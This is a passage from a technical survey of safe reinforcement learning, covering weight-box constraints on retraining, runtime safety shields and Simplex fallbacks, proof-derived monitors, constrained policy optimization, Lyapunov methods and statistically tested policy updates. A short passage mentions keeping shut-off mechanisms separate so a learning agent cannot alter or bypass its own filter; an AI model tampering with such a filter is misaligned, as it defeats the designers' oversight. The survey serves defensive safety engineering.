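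In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest range of weights within which a network can learn new tasks without losing its accuracy on an old one. They construct a box around the trained weights, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, and enlarge it as far as they can while the worst network inside still has the required accuracy. They again use interval bounds to find how inaccurate that network could be, but this time the weights vary and each input is fixed. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that the learner moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit. The guarantee holds for any training data and any training algorithm.

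What they guarantee is an average accuracy, and it comes with a confidence bound because they measure it on a finite sample. Suppose the designers want 95 per cent confidence that accuracy will stay above 90 per cent, and have 1,000 examples that played no part in training the network or choosing the box. The worst-case accuracy on those examples must then exceed 90 per cent by

√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039,

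or 3.9 percentage points. Even so, the network may get one case in ten wrong, so this is far weaker than a proof that it never outputs something forbidden.

The box can also leave too little room for learning. In one test, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then two more. When the box was simply made as large as possible, the network's accuracy on the new digits averaged only 20 per cent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised this to 73 per cent by using sample data from the new task to choose which weights could change, and freezing the other 82.5 per cent. Without such samples, the best average was 39 per cent. So the method works much better if the designers know roughly what the agent will have to learn.

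Each further task adds another box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap, so they have less room to change as the agent learns. If the designers have kept some of the old data, they can calculate a new box around the current weights, which restores some of this room but requires another check.

Interval bounds also become looser as networks get deeper. Small changes in the early layers pass through all the later ones, so the method may in effect freeze the early layers. In tests with ResNet18, a larger image network, and with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only a final part of the system. On small networks the extra computation was moderate. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds instead of 16, including 13 seconds to compute the box.

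### A policy that cannot forget where the holes are

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the same idea to policies and obtain a constraint without exceptions. Their method needs a list of the unsafe actions in each state. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice. The designers don't need to know anything else about how the environment works.

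Softmax gives even unsafe actions some probability, so Anisimov and colleagues assume that the deployed agent always takes the most probable action. If k actions are safe in a given state, the agent will take one of them whenever their probabilities add up to more than k/(k + 1). The most probable safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe ones together have less than that. If three of four actions are safe, the threshold is 75 per cent.

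They then compute a box of weights in which every policy passes this test in every state that has an unsafe action, and keep all later training within it. Their theorem is that no policy produced along the way will choose an unsafe action in the original task. It rests on four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one.
- The original policy passes the test.
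- The agent always takes the most probable action.

The experiment used Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent must cross the ice without falling into a hole. The agent learned one arrangement of holes and then another. The table shows averages over ten runs. EWC, the penalty method, discourages but does not forbid changes to weights that mattered for the first arrangement.

| Retraining method | First lake: dangerous states handled safely | First lake: safe episodes | Second lake: success |
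|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty (EWC) | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Weights kept in the box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unrestricted agent made the wrong choice in only 12 per cent of the dangerous states, yet nine out of ten episodes ended in a hole because its usual route passed through a state where it chose wrongly. In a second game, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. Policies trained without the box were unsafe in 7 per cent of dangerous states but never entered these states in the original game, so test runs would have shown no failures.

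An agent that stays safe can still get worse at its task. In the apple game, the agent's reward in the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 even though its weights never left the box. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do the new task.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the holes in the second lake. To cover them, the designers need a new list of unsafe actions and a box for both lakes. Even in the first lake, the proof applies only to an agent that takes its most probable action, whereas agents usually try less probable ones while they learn. Training therefore has to take place in simulation or with some other protection.

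For networks that learn by gradient descent, this seems the closest counterpart so far to Gordon's safe operators, but the evidence comes from grids of at most 8 × 8 squares. On the largest grid, the restricted agent did slightly worse on the new task than an unrestricted one. Anisimov and colleagues expect the boxes to become too restrictive for larger networks. The method also has to list every dangerous state, which is impossible if states vary continuously. It checks only the next step, so an action that makes a fall unavoidable two steps later can count as safe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list of unsafe actions from a shield, which could extend the method to constraints that involve several steps.

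## Can an agent learn freely if a separate filter blocks forbidden actions?

Besides supplying a list of unsafe actions for training, a shield can stay in place as a safety filter while the agent acts. It checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a violation. Designers have to verify only the filter, which is small and fixed, while the learner can be a neural network of any size that keeps changing. But they also have to know which actions are dangerous, and that depends on what can happen afterwards.

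### How far ahead must a filter look?

Suppose a policy controls a car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses between accelerating at 3 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². The constraint is that the car never hits the obstacle.

A filter that looked only one step ahead would block acceleration only if the car would hit the obstacle within 0.1 seconds. An accelerating car covers 1.015 metres in that time, so the filter would still let the car accelerate with 1.02 metres of clear road, even though it needs 10 metres to stop. A useful filter has to keep the car out of every state from which a collision is unavoidable.

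At speed v, a car that brakes at b needs v²/2b metres to stop. If it first accelerates at a for T seconds, it covers vT + aT²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + aT. The filter should therefore allow acceleration only if the length of clear road, d, satisfies

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b.

With the figures above, this comes to 1.015 + 10.3²/10, or about 11.62 metres. With any less, the filter makes the car brake.

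Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the same formula for a train that must stop before the end of the track assigned to it. One can prove by induction that the rule works, using the statement that the car can still stop in time (d ≥ v²/2b):

1. The statement must be true when the filter takes over.
2. Braking keeps it true, because every metre the car covers while braking shortens its stopping distance by a metre.
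3. Accelerating keeps it true, because the filter allows it only after checking that the car could still stop afterwards.

This proof does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it holds before, during, and after learning.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers used this idea before they applied it to learning agents. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one (Crenshaw 2008). The aim is to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second. In the car, the learned policy would be the high-performance controller, and the high-assurance controller would only brake.

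Bak (2009) explains in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* that engineers use this design because they often cannot verify all of a machine's control software. Instead, they verify the simple controller and the logic for switching to it. They have to show that the simple controller keeps the machine safe when it takes over in any state within some region, and that the switch happens before the machine leaves that region. Both proofs need a model of the machine and its surroundings, but not of the complex controller.

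A separate filter works best if the machine has an obvious safe fallback. A car can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be a complicated manoeuvre that is hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verifying the backup controller in advance. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the checks must always finish in time.

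### Shields computed from temporal logic

For some constraints, a program can work out the fallback by itself. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a constraint in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a finite description of everything the environment might do. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation:

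1. The program combines the automaton for the constraint with the abstraction. Each state of the game records both.
2. It marks every state in which the constraint is violated as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if the environment has a move there after which all the agent's actions lead to lost states. It repeats this until it finds no more.
4. The shield then permits exactly those actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

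One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Solving a game with 602 states automatically produces a shield that refuses to open the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it could let in 6 litres before it was allowed to close again, with nothing flowing out.

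Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the constraint if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, so it avoids the dead ends that Gordon had to exclude by requiring complete plans. It interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and the agent's observations could then cause a violation.

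A shield cannot enforce a response constraint that has no deadline, because no single action breaks it. If the constraint has a deadline, such as "within ten steps", there is a last moment to act, and a shield can make the agent act by then.

If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the program counts the game as won by the agent. This is logically sound because the proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction. But the shield then permits every action from that point on, just when the designers have learned that their model is wrong. They would presumably prefer an alarm or a cautious fallback.

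In four simulated tasks, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. A car learning to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of the experiment. The shields for the car, the tank and two small grid worlds each took two seconds or less to compute. But these were easy cases. The grid worlds had exact abstractions, and the car's shield only needed data on which side a wall was near. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have mostly demonstrated shields on small tasks with discrete states.

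### Barrier functions and monitors derived from proofs

For machines that move continuously, a barrier function B can replace the table of lost states. With a filter, the proof only requires that *some* action keeps B at or below 0, not that the policy chooses it. The filter can choose that action instead, so retraining the policy cannot break the proof.

For the car, B = v²/2b − d is such a function. If the car can also accelerate more gently, the filter can pick the permitted acceleration closest to the one the policy proposes. With 11.3 metres of clear road, the filter reduces a proposed 3 m/s² to about 1.45 m/s², and with 11 metres the car has to hold its speed. The proof relies on the equations of motion, and a learned B would need verifying too.

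Another type of filter comes directly from a proof. Designers describe a controller that leaves choices open, such as "brake, or accelerate if there is enough clear road", and prove that every sequence of these choices is safe. They do this in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes. The theorem prover *KeYmaera X* then uses a technique called ModelPlex to derive a formula that relates the current values of speed, position and so on to the next ones. At each step, the filter only has to evaluate this formula. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the technique to a neural network that drives on a highway, and points out that the network can remain a black box.

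### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the road is wet and the car can only brake at 4 m/s². To accelerate safely, it needs 1.015 + 10.3²/8, or about 14.28 metres of clear road. A filter built for 5 m/s² will let it accelerate with only 11.62 metres. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s, or 17 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it assumes better brakes than the car has. The car would also crash if a sensor overestimated the clear road by three metres.

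Learning can make errors in the filter's model more dangerous. An agent rewarded for speed will learn to accelerate whenever the filter allows it, and so spend much of its time at the filter's limit, where the error matters. A more cautious policy might have driven for years without getting close enough to that limit to reveal the error. A good record from before retraining is therefore weak evidence that the filter's model is accurate.

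ModelPlex offers some protection here. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes controller monitors, which check whether the proof allows an action, and model monitors, which check whether the world behaves as the proof assumes. After 0.1 seconds of braking from 10.3 m/s, the wet car would be travelling at 9.9 m/s instead of the predicted 9.8, and a model monitor with accurate measurements would detect the difference. But by then the car has about 9.6 metres left and needs more than 12 to stop. The monitor helps only if the car has tested its brakes earlier, while it still had enough room to stop.

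In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) have the agent respond to such an alarm by no longer trying to be efficient and instead trying to learn how to return to a part of the state space where the model is accurate. They prove that their way of combining learning with verified control preserves the safety guarantees, but these hold only where reality matches the model, so nothing guarantees that the agent will return in time. The 2019 work goes further and repairs the model, changing the equations, the controller and the proof together so that the new model has its own safety proof.

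### A filter that learns about its world

Designers who do not know how well the brakes will work can design the filter for the worst case. A filter that assumes braking of 4 m/s² is safe on wet and dry roads, but on a dry road it blocks harmless acceleration whenever there are between 11.62 and 14.28 metres of clear road ahead.

Feng and colleagues let the filter start with cautious limits and use statistical inference to make them less cautious as the agent takes measurements. Before deployment, the designers prove that the filter is safe as long as its limits are true. Each new limit has a small chance of being false. Suppose 25 measurements of the car's braking average 5 m/s², and each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the designers accept a one in a thousand risk of error, the filter can use a lower limit of 4.69 m/s² and allow acceleration with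 about 12.3 metres of clear road. If they accept only a one in ten million risk, the lower limit drops to 4.48 m/s² and the car needs about 12.9 metres.

The designers fix a risk budget ε in advance, and each of these inferences uses part of it. The main theorem is that the agent remains safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Only new conclusions about the world use the budget, so the policy can change any number of times without reducing it. Once the budget runs out, the limits stay fixed, and the agent can go on learning under them.

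The agent can also learn which measurements to combine and when to use its budget, but it must choose before it sees their values. Otherwise it could select the measurements that happened to make the brakes look good. For the same reason, it may use each measurement only once.

The table shows average rewards after training. Neither type of shield allowed a single crash, in training or in testing.

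| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes without a shield, training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 / 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 / 0 |
| Train on more regular tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 / 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 / 0.7 |
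| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 / 25.0 |

Excluding the robot, the agents lost between 33 and 42 per cent of their reward with the fixed shield, and at most 16 per cent with the adaptive one. The robot could not do its task at all with the fixed shield. The shield must keep the robot from falling into the river, and because it never learns where the bridge is, it can never let the robot cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to walk up to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

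The simulations satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes shows that the theorem and the software work as intended, but not that the models would fit a real railway. The rewards are more informative, because no theorem guaranteed that the shielded agents would earn rewards so close to those of the unshielded ones.

The probabilities also add up over time. In all the tasks except the hill, the budget was one in ten million per episode, so over a million episodes the guarantee would allow up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one violation. The inference assumes that the unknown quantities stay constant or vary in a way the designers have described. For example, if the designers know that the effect of a slope on the train changes by at most k per metre, they can still use a limit established 50 metres back by adding 50k to it. But if it starts to rain and the model does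 not allow for that, the filter will wrongly rely on measurements from the dry road.

### Does a filtered agent still do its job?

Gordon raised an objection to run-time checks in a footnote to her 2000 paper. An agent could satisfy an invariance constraint by refusing the forbidden action whenever it came up, but this would not ensure that the plan without that action was a good one. For example, if a rover's route leads through a forbidden area, the filter could stop it at the edge while the policy keeps selecting the same step until the battery runs out.

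This is a good reason not to expect a finished policy to work well once a filter is added. It is a weaker objection if the agent learns with the filter in place. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the environment and the shield together form a new environment of the same mathematical type. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary environments of this type will therefore find the best policy the shield permits, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state and the way the shield replaces actions does not change over time. Even then, the best permitted policy may be useless, as it was for the robot that could not cross the river.

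An agent that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. When the filter replaces an action, the designers can credit the proposed action with the reward that the replacement earned. Proposing acceleration at every step is then a good policy for the car, because the filter brakes whenever necessary. Without the filter, this policy drives the car into the obstacle.

The designers can instead punish the agent for each unsafe proposal. The agent then learns to avoid many of them, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, whichever rule the designers choose. Removing it would require a separate proof about the policy, and a new one after each round of retraining. Ordinary training can't replace these proofs. In the aircraft task, the unshielded agents crashed almost a thousand times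 during training and still crashed 25 times in 10,000 steps of testing.

### From verified plans to run-time checks

Two of the three lines of research that followed Spears's work also moved towards checks during operation. She told Muehlhauser that researchers at NASA Ames quickly took up her work after she gave a talk there around 2000. In their comparisons with a reference model, they used control-theory properties such as stability instead of temporal logic. A later NASA project, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, aimed to keep aircraft safe in unexpected adverse conditions.

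John Rushby started the work at SRI International, a research institute in California. By 2009 he was proposing a structured argument that a system is safe, called a safety case, which would lead to a monitor of the system's performance in operation. His colleague Ashish Tiwari worked on verifying adaptive neural networks for the NASA project. At the University of Southern California, Milind Tambe and others used plans that account for chance and incomplete knowledge of the world.

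A monitor that compares a system with a reference model can detect that something has gone wrong. By itself it is not a safety filter, because it prevents a violation only if there is still time to act and a safe alternative to switch to.

Spears came to prefer run-time checking because formal methods need so much computation on complex problems. She still wanted precise guarantees for tasks such as controlling an aircraft's wing so that the plane doesn't stall, but thought many other tasks could do without them. Her preferred design had two levels. The lower level was a physics-based controller, like those she had developed for robot swarms, which return to formation after a disturbance much as a physical system would. The upper level was a monitor that enforced strict guarantees when needed.

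The later results support her view of the learner, since a filter can block forbidden actions by a network that is too large, or changes too often, to verify. They don't show that run-time checks can replace formal methods, because the filters with the strongest guarantees come from proofs. Designers also face the difficulty of scaling again when they have to model the world. A few lines of algebra are enough to model a car and a stationary obstacle, but nobody has a comparable model of everything that could destroy a user's files.

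Spears also wanted the monitoring and shut-off mechanisms of autonomous devices to be separate from the devices' control systems and disconnected from the internet, so that nobody could tamper with them. The same separation helps keep a learning agent from altering or bypassing its own filter.

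## Can the learning algorithm itself guarantee the result?

A safety filter corrects the actions of an agent that is free to learn anything. Other researchers have tried to build the constraint into the learning algorithm, so that it produces only policies that satisfy the constraint. Some algorithms limit the average penalty for the agent's behaviour, some restrict the agent to actions that bring it closer to a goal, and some test each new policy before the agent uses it.

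### Limiting the average cost

In constrained optimisation, the agent receives a reward for doing its task and incurs a cost for behaving badly. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 at every step it spends in an unsafe area. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a limit d. The expected cost is

J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

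where cₜ is the cost at step t and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later costs count less. With γ = 0.99, a robot that spends all its time in the unsafe area has a total cost of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a limit of 25 lets it spend roughly a quarter of its time there.

An algorithm may satisfy the limit at the end of training and still exceed it on the way. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the limit. Each update in their algorithm has four steps:

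1. The agent acts with its current policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm uses these records to estimate how a small change of policy would affect both.
3. It picks the change with the highest estimated reward, provided that the estimated cost is at most d and the new policy differs from the old one by no more than a step size η. (The difference is the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the actions have changed, averaged over the states the agent visits.)
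4. If there is no such change, it makes one that only reduces the cost.

More data cannot make the cost estimate exact. The records come from states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy π′ is nevertheless limited:

J(π′) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Suppose the agent takes one action from the new policy and then goes back to the old one. ε is the largest difference this makes to the expected cost across all starting states.

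With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the limit is 25, the theorem guarantees a cost of at most 165. But the robot's cost can never exceed 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The added term is this large mainly because of the squared factor, and with γ = 0.9 it would be only 1.3. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, η would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the term to 1. Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that is guaranteed to satisfy the limit exactly, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use.

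In their experiments, the cost stayed near the limit in every task, far closer than the theorem requires. They trained neural networks to control a simulated moving point, four-legged robot and humanoid. One task was to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. For the moving point, the cost matched the limit almost exactly. With an older method that gradually adjusts the penalty for costs, the cost sometimes rose well above the limit during training. A fixed penalty was very hard to choose. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

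The bound is much higher than these measurements because it has to cover every possible environment, including one where a slight change of policy leads to much worse states. The simulated robots evidently did not face such an environment. But the measurements don't guarantee anything about another machine, and the theorem doesn't account for errors from estimating costs from a limited sample. Achiam and colleagues allowed for these errors by adding a safety margin to the cost in most of their tasks.

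The bound applies separately to each update and does not grow with the number of updates, because each one starts from a new estimate of the current cost. It does not hold when the algorithm has to fall back on the fourth step.

### What an average allows

Even an agent that satisfies the limit exactly may violate a "never" constraint. If each crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.05, the agent may crash on one journey in twenty. Discounting makes this worse because later crashes count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so a limit of 0.01 allows a policy that crashes at step 500 every time.

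A limit of 0 would rule out crashes, because nonnegative costs average 0 only if they are all 0. But the theorem would still add 140 to that limit, and no finite set of records can show that a probability is exactly 0. Limits on expected cost are better suited to quantities such as wear or energy use, where only the total matters.

Later algorithms control more than the average. *TRC* (2023) limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst 5 per cent. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) is designed to satisfy constraints in each state with high probability. Its theory often allows only very small steps, so the practical version takes larger ones and can violate the constraints because of approximation errors.

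*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after an inequality that uses a quantity's mean and spread to limit how often it is far above its mean. For example, if the cost of a run has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, at most 5²/(5² + 15²), or 10 per cent, of runs can cost 25 or more. A limit on how often costs are high is closer to what a designer of a safe machine wants to know. However, the worst-case bound for this algorithm has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and again leaves out estimation errors.

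*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the discounted total with the long-run average cost per step, so a late crash counts as much as an early one. Its theory again allows some violation in the worst case. These algorithms seem useful for training well-behaved policies, but the results still need to be checked.

### Only actions that lead towards the goal

A Lyapunov function L gives every state a number that must fall until the system reaches its goal. Designers can use one to verify a finished policy, but in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) choose L before learning starts and then offer the agent only actions that reduce it.

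Let T be the set of goal states, and let L be positive everywhere outside T. If every available action either takes the system into T or reduces L by at least Δ, the system reaches T from any state s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. For example, if L starts at 10 and each action reduces it by at least 0.5, the system must reach T within 20 steps, because otherwise L would have fallen to 0 outside T. The system also avoids all states where L is above 10 before reaching T.

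This gives the designers both a "never" constraint and an "eventually" constraint with a deadline, which Gordon's method could not handle. The proof covers every sequence of available actions, including random ones, so the policy can change any number of times without a new check. If chance can push the system the wrong way, a weaker theorem guarantees that the system will reach T with probability 1, but without a deadline, as long as L has an upper limit and the probability of moving down by Δ never falls below some positive minimum.

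In one test, Perkins and Barto used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, so L was the energy it still needed. They compared agents with different sets of actions, in 25 runs each, and stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds.

| Available actions | Success in first ten tests | Average time, first ten tests | Average time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
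|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions that add energy | 100% | 25 s | 21.0 s | 35 s |
| The same, plus constant push left or right | 96% | 71 s | 19.8 s | stopped |
| Only constant push left or right | 82% | 222 s | 19.5 s | stopped |
| Constant push, plus a controller for balancing at the top | 50% | 584 s | 18.7 s | stopped |

In the first three rows, the motor also switched off automatically once the pendulum had enough energy to reach the top. The agent in the first row never failed, even before it had learned much. The agent in the second row could have chosen the same actions but did not have to, and some of its tests ran out of time. Designers therefore have to remove the other actions to get the guarantee.

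The restricted agent also ended up slowest. The pendulum gains little energy while it is turning round, so briefly pushing against its motion to turn it sooner can save time. The restricted agent could not do this, because it temporarily reduces the energy. With a simulated robot arm, the restriction raised the average cost at the end of training from 284 to 320 but cut the cost of the worst single test from 244,510 to 2,412. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if failures are expensive.

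Perkins and Barto mention Gordon's work as a related approach, in which each change must pass a model checker. They were unsure whether this would be useful for systems with infinitely many states, such as a pendulum, which can be at any angle. Their own method needs no check during learning, but its designers must know a suitable L and how the system responds to each action. It mainly suits tasks such as reaching, holding or following a target.

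Perkins and Barto acknowledged that designers who know the system that well could train the agent in simulation, where nothing it tries does any harm. The restriction would still help to show that the final policy is safe, but much of the reason for learning in the field would be gone. They suggested looking for a single L that works for a whole class of systems, so that an agent could learn which system it faced, but this was only a conjecture.

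### Learning how a machine responds

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) deals with machines whose behavior the designers know only roughly. The agent starts with a cautious policy and moves to bolder ones as measurements allow.

In the example of the vehicle that steers back to the centre of its lane, suppose a steering command u moves the vehicle by gu, and the designers know only that g is between 0.5 and 2.5. If the vehicle is at distance d from the centre and the policy commands −0.5d, its next position is between −0.25d and 0.75d, so it always gets closer. The command −d would be better if g were near 1, but with g = 2.5 it would take the vehicle to −1.5d, which is on the other side and further from the centre. Once measurements have narrowed g down to between 0.9 and 1.1, the agent can safely use −d, which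 leaves the vehicle at most 0.1d from the centre.

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It improves the policy using its current model of the machine.
2. It finds the largest region in which L is sure to fall under this policy, given how uncertain the model still is.
3. Inside that region, it looks for the state and action about which the model is most uncertain, among those that cannot take the machine out of the region.
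4. It drives the machine there, takes a measurement, and updates the model.

The designers have to supply quite a lot beforehand:

- a rough model of the machine, and a limit on how sharply its behaviour can change from one state to the next;
- a statistical model whose margins of error are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ, for every state, every action and any amount of data;
- a Lyapunov function;
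- an initial policy that is already safe in some small region.

Given these conditions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every region the algorithm ever calculates is safe for its corresponding policy. The risk does not add up over successive updates, because the margins of error already allow for all of them. The agent is also under less time pressure than Gordon's lander, since it can safely keep using its current policy until a better one is ready.

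The algorithm is hard to scale to states with many dimensions. It checks L at the points of a grid and uses the limit on sharp changes to cover the gaps between them. With 100 values in each dimension, a pendulum needs 10,000 points, because its state has two dimensions, angle and speed. The state of Achiam's four-legged robot has 32 dimensions, which would take 10⁶⁴ points. Constrained Policy Optimization can train that robot, but its guarantee is much weaker.

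In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay upright, although the initial model underestimated its mass and left out friction. A neural network learned to control it much better, and after 50 measurements the region the algorithm could show to be safe had grown considerably. The pendulum never fell. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the margins of error in their theory too cautious and used two standard deviations instead. That margin makes an error unlikely at any one state, but not across all states, so the theorem's full guarantee does not cover the experiment.

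A suitable L is also hard to find. A mechanical system's energy is a good candidate, but *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes constructing L as challenging when designers don't know how the system behaves. Its method trains a neural network to serve as L, and that network then needs verifying like any other learned certificate.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses Lyapunov functions in constrained optimisation, with the aim of keeping agents safe during and after training. If the constraint limits only the expected cost, individual violations remain possible.

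### Testing a policy before the agent may use it

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes algorithms that search freely but whose results are accepted only if they pass a test. The paper calls these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation* series.

The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, under which a policy is acceptable if g is at most 0, and chooses a probability of error δ. If D is the data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns, the algorithm must satisfy

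Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability concerns the data. If many hospitals collected data in the same way and each ran the algorithm once, on average at most a share δ of them would receive an unacceptable policy. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
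3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper limit on g for this candidate.
4. If the limit is at most 0, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The test needs separate data because the algorithm picked the candidate for its good results on the first part of the data. Suppose 1,000 policies each cause a violation in 10 per cent of trials. After 20 trials of each, about 120 will, by chance, have caused no violations, and a search for the safest policy will choose one of these.

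In the 2025 proposal by Wang and colleagues for self-modifying agents, a change is also accepted only if it passes a test on separate data. That test requires a reduction in average error, whereas a Seldonian test can use any constraint the user can measure.

One experiment concerned type 1 diabetes. The policy set how much insulin a patient should inject before a meal, and the constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than it was under the old one. A standard learning algorithm often returned policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned one in 200 simulated trials, and it improved the policy with one to five months of data.

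The agent could test the new policy without trying it out, using data collected under the old policy. A method called importance sampling gave more weight to days on which the new policy would have been more likely to make the same decisions. This protects the patient during learning, but it works poorly if the two policies rarely agree, because few of the recorded days are relevant.

Users also do not need to know what causes the harm. *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts website about these algorithms, gives the example of a medical researcher who only has to mark which blood sugar records contain dangerous lows. According to the website, an algorithm may find no solution because the user has asked for something impossible, such as meeting definitions of fairness that contradict each other, or wants very high confidence from very little data.

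An agent that gets no solution can keep its old policy. As with Gordon's failed checks, this is safe only if the old policy still suits the circumstances.

### How many trials does the test need?

Hoeffding's inequality provides a simple version of the test. Suppose each trial has a cost between 0 and 1, the trials are independent, and n of them have an average cost c. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average is then at most

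c + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the limit is 0.05, the measured average is 0.03 and the confidence level is 95 per cent. After 2,000 trials, the upper confidence bound is 0.03 + √(2.996/4,000), or about 0.057, and the policy fails. After 8,000 trials with the same average, the bound is about 0.044, and the policy passes. The policy may be equally safe in both cases, since a failure only means that the data do not yet show that the policy is within the limit. At this average, about 3,750 trials would be enough to pass.

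Student's t-test usually needs less data. If each cost is 0 or 1, it gives an upper limit of about 0.036 after 2,000 trials, so the policy passes. But it assumes the average of the costs follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true and can be badly wrong when violations are rare. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

For very rare violations, designers can use the probability of a clean record instead. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they need a number of clean trials n such that (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which gives

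n ≥ ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million.

A single violation raises the number of trials required to about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 trillion trials even with no violations, because it does not account for how little the results vary.

If one trial is a day of insulin doses, three million trials would take one patient more than 8,000 years. Ten thousand patients could provide them in 300 days, but only if they all used the same policy and it did not change during that time. A simulator can produce millions of trials quickly, but those trials show only how the policy behaves in the simulator.

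### A budget for errors

A learning agent needs a new test for every new policy, and each test may wrongly pass an unsafe one. Suppose the agent produces twenty new policies, each slightly over the limit and each with a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

An error budget, like the one in Feng and colleagues' adaptive filter, prevents this by dividing a fixed total risk among the tests. The probability of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent. With a total of 5 per cent and twenty tests, each test gets 0.25 per cent. In the example with Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the number of trials needed per test from about 3,750 to about 7,500. The number only doubles, even though the required confidence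 is much higher, because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

The designers do not even have to know how often the agent will learn. They can give test number k a share of

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

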